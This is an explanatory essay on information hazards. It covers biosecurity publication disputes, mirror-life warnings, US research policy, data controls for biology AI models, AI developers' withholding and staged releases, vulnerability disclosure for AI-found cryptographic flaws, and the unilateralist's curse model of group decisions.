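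By the time the advisory board saw the two manuscripts, a conference audience already knew the main finding, and the papers were under review at *Science* and *Nature*. Lewis and colleagues write that the board recommended against publication. Evans and colleagues write, more exactly, that the board asked the journals to leave out key details of the methods. The board withdrew that request in 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers and further argued that they were valuable to public health. The editors and authors could decide throughout whether to publish, and both papers appeared that year. The Dutch government tried to use export controls, and influenza researchers agreed to a moratorium.

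Much of later American policy grew out of this dispute. A 2012 policy let agencies classify the work or ask researchers to redact a paper voluntarily, although Reagan's directive made classification difficult. In 2014 the government paused funding for "gain-of-function" studies on influenza and two coronaviruses. These studies give a pathogen new properties, such as easier transmission. In 2016 the board advised that some of these experiments should not happen at all, but noted that the government had no authority to redact a paper it did not own or control.

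In 2013 a group of scientists reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. Journals normally expect researchers to deposit genetic sequences in a public database, but the scientists themselves asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* for permission to publish without doing so. The editors agreed because no treatment existed.

Omitting the sequence kept it from terrorists, but also from most of the laboratories that could have developed a treatment or checked the claim. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. A commentary in the same journal warned that it was unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Even if the original group had no such motives, withholding the sequence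 made its error harder to find.

### What Lewis and colleagues recommended

Lewis and colleagues concluded that scientists should look for hazards before the work begins, because in all three cases the debate began only after the result existed. They also offered rules of thumb. Information is more dangerous the more it adds to what anyone can already find. If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover matters most, and it may be a broadly useful technique rather than an experimental result. Information deserves extra care if it substitutes for scarce money or skill, or if cheaper technology will make it more useful. Uncertainty about the size of a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

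They also asked scientists to state how much a finding would help people with good and bad intentions, starting from the worst plausible outcome. For the botulinum toxin, this was a terror weapon that few people could make, so the benefits of quick outside checking favoured at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, it was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that could threaten civilisation, so the case for publication had to be stronger. In practice, nearly the reverse happened, as the mousepox group published its more dangerous finding while the botulinum group held back.

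Finally, they recommended disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors. Between full openness and secrecy, scientists can check who is asking for a sequence, avoid pointing out how a discovery could do harm, or not write down the practical know-how that people learn at the bench. Every option had drawbacks for H5N1. Lewis and colleagues suggested treating nature as one of the bad actors, since secrecy about the mutations would hamper the people watching for a dangerous strain to evolve in birds.

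The botulinum case raises a problem for the advice to be cautious when uncertain, because the scientists were uncertain and their caution delayed the discovery that they were wrong. Lewis and colleagues partly resolve this by adding that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable. In practice, that would mean sending a worrying strain to a few qualified laboratories immediately instead of keeping it until a treatment exists.

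### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists chose to publicise a danger that few people had heard of. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that many predators of ordinary bacteria might be unable to consume it. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

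Most of the group had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. They recommended that nobody make them, that funders refuse to support attempts, and that governments consider controls on a few of the steps that would make it possible. They wanted related work on mirror-image drugs to continue.

A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. The forum post *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* reproduces the report authors' statement on why they released it. They acknowledged that publication "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development" and that this is not always the best way to deal with a threat, but they gave two reasons for publishing anyway. First, well-meaning scientists were already working towards mirror life and would probably create it if nobody objected. Second, making a mirror bacterium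 within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, so a malicious group could do little with the warning in the near term, while funders and suppliers could use it to avoid helping such a group by accident.

Lewis and colleagues had asked for this kind of comparison, which sets out the help to each side separately. The case for publishing holds because the threat is distant and needs large teams. The same reasoning would count against publishing a method that one person could use right away. Secrecy also had limited value, because Adamala and colleagues cite earlier discussions of the danger, and a commenter on the forum post recalled that the economist Robin Hanson had raised it 14 years before.

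Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that scientists rarely warn against a technology that some of them have spent years pursuing. The warning has since spread into policy circles. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a briefing from the research organisation RAND, expects that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The scientists in the debate largely agree that nobody should create it, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is proving harder than that agreement suggests.

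### American policy since May 2025

A new US dual-use policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for new rules on screening orders of synthetic DNA. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed in September without a policy. The replacement came more than ten months late.

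The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it escape immunity and recreating an extinct one. Footnotes add the creation of mirror organisms to the first of the seven outcomes, 19 months after the public warning about them.

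The policy's definition of those consequences lists "information hazard" among the harmful effects that research might have. The policy does not define the term or cite a source for it. On a plain reading, including the term means that an experiment that produced one of the seven outcomes could lose funding because of what people might learn from it, even if the organism never left the laboratory. Researchers must also consider "informational" risks when they assess their own proposals.

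The rules on publishing are much softer. Journals "should consider" special review procedures, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in its summary page of the same title (2026) that the policy safeguards knowledge from high-risk experiments but is not meant to impede publication. The policy applies control mainly at the funding stage, where Lewis and colleagues had wanted scientists to look for hazards. It also replaces the old list of organisms with a judgement of risk, which addresses one of their complaints. But fear of laboratory accidents, which grew after Covid-19, is enough to explain both changes.

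The policy also has a gap. It lists information hazards among its concerns but places few restrictions on research that produces only information. Purely computational research, including the design of novel biological agents, remains eligible for federal money unless it involves a foreign country or institution "of concern". Restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent.

### Data for training AI

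Other proposals address that gap by limiting the data used to train AI models for biology. These models learn from genetic sequences, molecular structures and records of what each one does, and the choice of data strongly affects what a model can do. A model never trained on the most sensitive pathogen data should be less able to help design a pathogen.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. The more a dataset could contribute to worrying abilities in an AI model, the higher its level and the tighter the controls on access. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls of this kind at the fiftieth anniversary of the original Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data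 governance in an age of AI* (2026), recommends that governments and funders restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data, keep nearly everything else open and review the restrictions regularly.

AI companies also decide what to withhold about their own models, but a developer acting alone can do little about data that stays public. Jassi Pannu, who worked on the data-level proposal and signed the mirror life warning, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that some developers already leave viral data out of training, but have to guess which data matter. Anyone who can retrain the finished model may then add the missing data from the web. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have access to the data, but not through anonymous downloads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recommends a similar approach for models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological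 AI Tools* (2026), with closer checks on users of riskier tools.

These proposals change the meaning of a data hazard. Bostrom's examples were single items, such as a sequence or a blueprint. In the proposals, the danger may come from a large collection whose individual records are harmless or have been public for years. This makes it harder to justify restricting any particular record and harder to control copies already in circulation, so the controls will probably work best on data that nobody has produced yet.

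Another worry is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. A post by a writer at the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), considers how the data levels would have worked in the first days of COVID-19. Laboratories around the world designed tests and vaccines from a genome that Chinese scientists had posted online in January 2020. A system that made each laboratory apply for access would have needed an emergency exception ready in advance.

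### Who decides, and at what cost?

Evans and colleagues doubt that scientists and editors should make the final decision on publication, because neither group has much training in security, the relevant intelligence may be secret, and both gain from publishing. Kennedy's remark about the 1918 virus shows how far an editor might go. But Evans and colleagues also note that authoritarian governments routinely defend censorship by calling speech dangerous. They would therefore allow some government restrictions, with safeguards from the theory of free speech so that no agency acts on its own estimate of harms and benefits without oversight.

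The American policy follows part of this advice. It creates one independent body to review borderline projects. The body must name its members and report on its recommendations each year. But the report may leave out anything that would compromise national security, so outsiders could have trouble judging the most important decisions.

Microbiologists object more strongly to the loss of defensive research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement from their American professional society, which warned that the prohibited categories are broad enough to impede the country's response to outbreaks. The government answers this concern in the policy itself, which allows the development of essential vaccines and treatments, counts such benefits in a project's favour and provides for faster review in emergencies.

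The record so far partly supports the critics. The 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025 remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the dispute. The article also quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured tighter control of risky experiments and thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gronvall, who helped bring the term "information hazard" into biosecurity, sees the policy as an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease.

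People sympathetic to the concept have a different complaint. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish say that calling something an "info hazard" ends discussions about biological risk, even when the information is already public. The person who raises the concern cannot explain it, since the explanation might be hazardous too, so nobody can check the claim. They point out that informal criticism has prevented accidents. In the early 1970s, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory mentioned a planned experiment that would put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria, and an outside scientist's objection made the group think through the danger. The work might have gone ahead if the student had kept quiet. Berg went on to lead the 1974 call for a pause.

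Someone who takes information hazards seriously can accept all of this. Lewis and colleagues considered the drawbacks of secrecy from the start, and proposed a middle course in which a worried scientist could consult a few competent people before deciding. But such a group can share the same blind spots, and outsiders still have to trust it. One reader welcomed the mirror life report because it gave people outside biosecurity at least one extreme danger they could examine for themselves.

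### A new name or new decisions?

Biosecurity mostly gave a new name to an existing debate. The mousepox paper came out eight years before Bostrom's first draft, and the editors who explained the botulinum decision wrote of dual-use concerns. Lewis and colleagues later applied the term "information hazard" to these cases. They used Bostrom's definition but none of his six modes, so the most original part of his article had the least influence. Their article adopted the idea by citing Bostrom, and most of them were his colleagues.

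The 2026 policy looks like a weak example of the fourth grade of uptake, since an institution has written the term into a rule. The policy would ban the same seven outcomes without the term, which it doesn't define. The term will matter only if reviewers use it to turn down an experiment that they consider physically safe.

Mirror life is the best candidate for a case in which the argument shaped a decision. The report compares the risk of drawing attention with the need for awareness, and one of the mirror-life group's funders, Open Philanthropy, has close ties to effective altruism, where such comparisons are routine. Yet Berg's group also issued a public warning, without the concept of an information hazard to guide it. The term may have made the mirror-life group's reasoning more explicit without changing what the group did.

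The concept has most clearly helped biosecurity by changing how people frame the problem. Dual-use rules depended on whether an experiment belonged on a list, while Lewis and colleagues asked who would learn what and how much it would help them. The plans for tiered access to data and AI tools address the same questions, though Bloomfield and colleagues kept the older terms "dual-use" and "of concern" in their title.

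## How do AI developers and security researchers decide what knowledge to withhold?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. AI researchers normally shared their code and models, so the decision surprised many of them. OpenAI pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields that had long debated what to publish.

### The staged release of GPT-2

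GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam or abuse. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, which differed in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. It held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It then released the larger versions in stages while it and outside partners studied the risks.

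| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that the policy kept the model from academics who wanted to study it, while any well-funded group could rebuild it from the paper. These critics were right that others could rebuild it, as by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-sized copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

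When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing misuse on public forums but had not found anyone doing it. The clearest demonstration of the danger came from Max Weiss, a Harvard student who used GPT-2 to write 1,001 fake public comments on a Medicaid proposal, more than half of all the comments the federal website received on it.

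There may be no known misuse because the model was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, because the delay helped, or because misuse went unnoticed. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy makes it less likely that the delay helped, since anyone who wanted a full-sized model could have had one from August.

OpenAI called its decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling the people who can repair a flaw before telling everyone else. GPT-2 had no flaw that anyone could repair, so the delay could only give people time to prepare, for example by building tools to detect machine-written text.

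### What developers leave out of model reports

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons, and outsiders could not tell how much each had influenced the decision.

Commercial motives matter less for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers typically publish scores and a general description of the tasks, but leave out most of the questions and the model's answers. The questions in a good test can themselves reveal dangerous knowledge, and a report that showed exactly where a model had helped a beginner past an obstacle would be useful to someone trying to make a weapon. One way to avoid this is to test for related but safer knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark did so in 2024 with 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which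 were released after sensitive material had been removed.

These omissions make a developer's safety claims harder to check. If a model scores poorly on a secret test, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is weak or the test is bad. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, partly addresses this. It lets developers redact the safety documents it requires, for reasons that include public safety and trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

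Developers can also publish results while restricting the model. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI staged Astra's release by who could use which abilities, rather than by model size as it had in 2019.

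The term "information hazard", usually shortened to "infohazard", is most common among people close to existential-risk studies. As a student in 2019, Connor Leahy rebuilt GPT-2 and decided not to release his copy. He later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, which published an "infohazard policy" in 2022 that sorted its projects into secret, private and public. Conjecture mainly wanted to contain ideas that might speed up the arrival of human-level AI. This concern differs from misuse because well-meaning readers could also cause the harm.

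### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers had written rules for withholding knowledge by 2000, eleven years before Bostrom's article. They now call the practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder privately reports a flaw to whoever maintains the software, or to a coordinating body if many products share it.
2. The maintainer confirms the flaw, judges how severe it is and obtains an identifying number for it from a public catalogue called CVE.
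3. The two sides agree on a date for disclosure, and the maintainer writes a fix.
4. The maintainer publishes the fix and a warning together.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, often after users have had time to install the fix.

Most people who find a flaw also give the company a deadline for repairing it. The best-known deadline is that of Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, which allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Without a deadline, a company could leave a flaw unrepaired for years while its customers remained exposed.

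### Publishing attacks on cryptography

Anthropic followed this procedure in July 2026 with an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which show that a message is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest key size, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

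Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies of its paper to the US government and industry, and published the full paper with working code on 28 July. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to the site PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the code endangered no users. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* that the code also made the result easy to check, because anyone could run it and see that it recovered keys. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to verify a subtler result, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, which Anthropic also published on 28 July.

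Anthropic shared its results on lattice cryptography standards, which organisations were already adopting, with outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that nobody could use the attack because it needs a large quantum computer and, even against the weakest version of the standards, far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The group urged AI companies to share more, including which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the companies had spent on each. Sharing this would save attackers some wasted work, but it would help designers more because they have to choose which systems to trust.

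### The December announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found flaws in the mathematics behind cryptography that people use every day, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

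This case differs from HAWK because the whole internet relies on the cryptography in question and replacing it will take years. Still, when the companies urged everyone to move to the new standards because those rest on different mathematics, they implied that the weaknesses lie in the older methods. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard, because a capable rival now knows that the weaknesses are worth looking for. It would be hard to persuade people to replace their cryptography without revealing this much.

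The vagueness also caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from exposure. The timing contributed to the confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that Anthropic published its November results on a Monday, and that on the Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades because of separate, private disclosures. A second government statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, and the price of bitcoin plunged.

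### The PHP leak

PHP runs on about 70% of websites whose server-side programming language is known. Its maintainers planned to disclose two critical flaws, together with fixes, on 21 October 2026. On 20 October someone posted the flaws' CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News, along with claims about their severity and the versions affected. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the post got the date wrong and overstated the severity. But even partial information can help attackers work out a flaw. The maintainers confirmed that fixes were coming and reserved the right to release them early. The European Union's emergency response team suggested isolating exposed systems in the meantime.

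The leak widened an existing danger, because at least one attacker already knew what it revealed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon observed attacks four days before the fixes. Arghire also reported "mass activity" soon after the fixes, but by 26 October SC Media UK had found no mass exploitation, only successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers.

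According to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, then admitted that it had found one of the flaws in 2024 and stalled over how to fix it. The foundation had kept the flaw secret without a deadline, and users stayed exposed for about two years. It was more open about a third flaw, which needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. That flaw is public while its fix waits for a routine release, according to Constantin's *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (2026).

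### What the idea of an information hazard adds

The companies' actions in the cryptography cases fit Bostrom's concept, but his term appears in neither Anthropic's account of HAWK nor the joint statement of December. Anthropic described its handling of HAWK as "responsible disclosure", and Poireault's report on PHP uses only ordinary computer-security terms. These cases are poor evidence that developers and researchers have adopted the concept, since the older practice of responsible disclosure explains nearly everything people did.

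The concept is more useful where coordinated disclosure doesn't work well. That practice assumes that somebody can fix the flaw fairly soon, after which the secret matters much less. A pathogen's genome can't be fixed, and broken cryptography can be fixed only slowly and incompletely, because an eavesdropper who recorded messages years ago could still decrypt them after everyone had switched to something better. Publishing the December methods could therefore do harm even after the switch, so a 90-day deadline would make little sense.

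Security researchers differ on whether to reveal that a flaw exists before anyone can fix it, and Bostrom's distinction between ideas and data also helps with this question. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing which product had a flaw about a week after reporting it to the maintainer, but without technical details. The PHP maintainers tried to keep even the CVE numbers secret. Project Zero in effect treated the idea that a flaw exists as fairly harmless and only the data, meaning the technical details, as dangerous. That is reasonable for a large program in which everyone already expects flaws, but less so for cryptography that most experts had believed sound.

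Bostrom's article gives no rule for when to end a secret. Existential-risk studies can learn from computer security why one is needed, as the two years that PHP lost show. Anthropic and OpenAI set the first half of 2027 as the date for moving their own systems to the new standards, but they set no date for publishing what they found.

### How long does a secret last?

Withholding a discovery protects people only until someone hostile makes it too. Two 2017 studies estimated how often this happens with software flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a private stock of flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data, put the figure at 15% to 20%. If those rates held steady, half of secret flaws would still be secret after about 12 years by the first estimate, and after three to four years by the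 second.

Both studies describe a time when people did most of the searching. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding its weakness, and a model then found it in 60 hours, so anyone with an equally capable model could probably repeat the discovery for a similar price. How long such a weakness stays secret depends mostly on how soon a hostile group gets a model that good.

The December statement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI reported finding weaknesses separately within months, would suggest that this will be soon if the weaknesses were the same, but the companies did not say that they were. If the weaknesses differ, the episode shows that there are several to find, which is a different worry from rediscovery. The two companies are also among the best equipped in the world, so their success shows little about what a criminal group could do and more about what rival AI companies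 and the governments behind them could do. The PHP case is ambiguous too, because the attackers of 17 October may have found the flaw themselves or heard about it from someone else.

A secret that won't last long can still be worth keeping if the problem is fixed before the secret gets out. The PHP maintainers needed to keep theirs for only a few more days. The December findings have to stay secret until most of the internet has changed its cryptography, and the companies themselves warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

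The US government has responded by trying to limit discovery as well as disclosure. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report of 7 December, cites unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for the researchers and a first look at any significant finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions.

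The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The best argument for a pause is that it would leave fewer results to steal. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. But a pause also keeps defenders from learning which systems they most urgently need to replace, and it does not stop a foreign laboratory from making the same discoveries first.

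## What is the unilateralist's curse, and where has it been applied?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful acts to happen too often when any member of a group can carry them out alone, as when several people know a secret and any of them can reveal it. If the members judge the act independently and follow their own judgement, it takes only one person who overrates the benefits for the act to happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this happens even when everyone wants what is best for the world and nobody is biased. The article grew out of a 2013 draft. The phrase had already appeared in the title of a 2012 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at Bostrom's institute.

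Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. In another example, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it, although the four governments thought to know the secret had each decided to keep it. Bostrom and colleagues thought it too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

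### The model

Suppose N agents can each take an action whose true value to the world, V*, is unknown. Each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a distribution F, where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x.

If V* is negative, an agent rightly holds back as long as their error is smaller than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that somebody takes the harmful action is therefore:

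P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1 and errors follow a standard normal distribution, a single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 82% with ten. A larger group is more likely to contain someone with a large error, even though its members are just as careful.

The same errors are much less likely to prevent a beneficial action than to cause a harmful one. If V* is +1, the action fails to happen only when every agent underrates it enough to decide against it, and with five agents the chance of that is about one in 10,000. Overestimates and underestimates are equally common in the model, but the action happens if even one agent is optimistic enough to take it.

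Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. If bidders' estimates of an item's value are right on average, the highest estimate is probably too high, and the person who made it tends to win and overpay. The main difference is that bidders care about their own profit, while the agents in the model of the unilateralist's curse care about the common good.

The model contrasts with the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which shows that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Under the same conditions, the highest estimate in the group becomes less reliable, so whether a large group of well-meaning people acts wisely or recklessly can depend on whether it follows its typical opinion or its most extreme one.

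The problem reverses when any one agent can block an action. The most pessimistic agent then decides the outcome, and in a group of five there is a 58% chance that at least one agent will veto a beneficial action with a value of +1. Bostrom and colleagues mention the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example, though they acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes about the common good.

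### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The paper describes three ways to do this.

The agents can pool their information and reasoning, which works best in the model but is often impractical. People may not know who else is in a position to act, and if the action is publishing a hazardous discovery, telling the others about it may itself cause the harm. People can also go on disagreeing after they have heard all the evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who share starting beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree, but real people rarely meet those conditions.

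An agent who cannot talk to the others can still discount their own estimate of an action's value. Sensible bidders at an auction ask what the item would be worth if their estimate were the highest, and bid less accordingly. Likewise, an agent can ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate should be before an agent acts on it. The threshold is zero for a lone agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

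Those figures assume that the true value comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and that the agents' errors are independent and equally large. They also assume that all the agents know this, know how many of them there are and follow the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could often make such a calculation, since few real decisions come with a value on a single scale.

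Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent act, removes the curse, because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist. A majority vote is better, since it draws on everyone's judgement and a single extreme opinion can't decide it. Agents who cannot hold a vote can try to imagine how one would go, or defer to existing laws and customs that restrain people from acting alone.

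The table compares these rules for five agents under the assumptions above.

| Rule | Chance of taking an action worth −1 | Chance of taking an action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an estimate above zero acts | 58% | almost 100% |
| Only the tallest may act | 16% | 84% |
| Anyone with an estimate above 1.13 acts | 8% | 95% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The group acts if its average estimate is above zero | 1% | 99% |

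It is less clear who should vote. A vote among those able to act may favour action, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Including everyone affected seems fairer, but outsiders can't judge whether to publish a secret without learning it. A country might also want to vote but plan to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues left these questions open.

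### Shared errors and mixed motives

Experts who read the same papers and trained in the same places tend to make the same mistakes, whereas the model assumes that their errors are independent. If half the variance in each agent's error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five agents takes the harmful action falls from 58% to 41%, and for ten agents it falls from 82% to 54%. If the agents' errors are identical, the chance is 16% for a group of any size.

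Shared errors also make the remedies less effective. With the same degree of overlap, a group of five that acts on its average estimate makes the mistake about 10% of the time instead of 1%. Consulting colleagues is therefore less useful than in the model if they all belong to the same small field. It would be better to consult a few people who are likely to make different errors.

A bias that everyone shares causes a different problem. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) noted that if everyone is too optimistic, even a single agent may well go ahead with a harmful action. A vote among the same people would not correct this. If everyone is too pessimistic, the bias can offset the curse, though in a large enough group someone will usually be optimistic enough to act.

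Self-interest changes the problem more fundamentally. A company may judge correctly that releasing a product will make it richer and leave others worse off. Advising the company to discount its estimate would not help, because the estimate is accurate. Restraining the company requires a law, a liability rule or a bargain with those the release would harm. Most real disputes mix honest disagreement with conflicting interests, and the principle of conformity addresses only the disagreement.

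In the model, each agent decides once, but a laboratory that declines to publish this year can reconsider next year under a new director. Each reconsideration is another chance for someone to be too optimistic, so the model may understate the danger when the option to act stays open for decades.

### Dissenters who were right

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, as the principle suggests, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that much recognised progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. In the 2013 draft they also admitted that the principle seemed to have the "embarrassing" implication that Galileo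 should have obeyed the Church, but they left Galileo out of the 2016 article.

They offer several replies. One is that history may remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who did damage. Another is that Ellsberg's imagined electorate could also include the American public, which might have voted for the leak. This second reply reconciles the example with the principle but weakens the principle, because nearly any dissenter can think of a wider public that they believe would agree with them.

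Bostrom and colleagues' most important reply is that the curse may have done good by offsetting excessive deference to authority. If scholars in past centuries deferred far too much, a tendency for lone optimists to act would have moved the world closer to the right amount of independence. They suggest that this deference has weakened, at least in science, which now rewards originality. In the 2013 draft, they warned that if much of it remains, removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

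In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a 2020 essay on the online forum LessWrong, David Hornbein argued that people still face many pressures not to act alone, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits, imprisonment and the loss of funding or promotion. A general principle of conformity would add to these pressures. Hornbein's examples of people who did good by defying others include Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Hornbein also argued that people already understand the danger in weapons technology and other areas that need special caution, and that anyone urging restraint there should point to specific harms.

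Some readers of the essay replied that these heroes fall outside the model, because Galileo and the Church had different values and many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers exposed. This is a fair defence of the model's mathematics, but it also means the model applies less often. Another reader proposed a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that people should form their opinions independently, because agreement among independent minds is better evidence, and then consult many opinions before doing anything important.

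The objection is also weaker against discounting than against voting. An agent who applies a higher threshold can still act alone if the case seems strong enough. Ellsberg might have cleared such a threshold even though he would have lost the vote.

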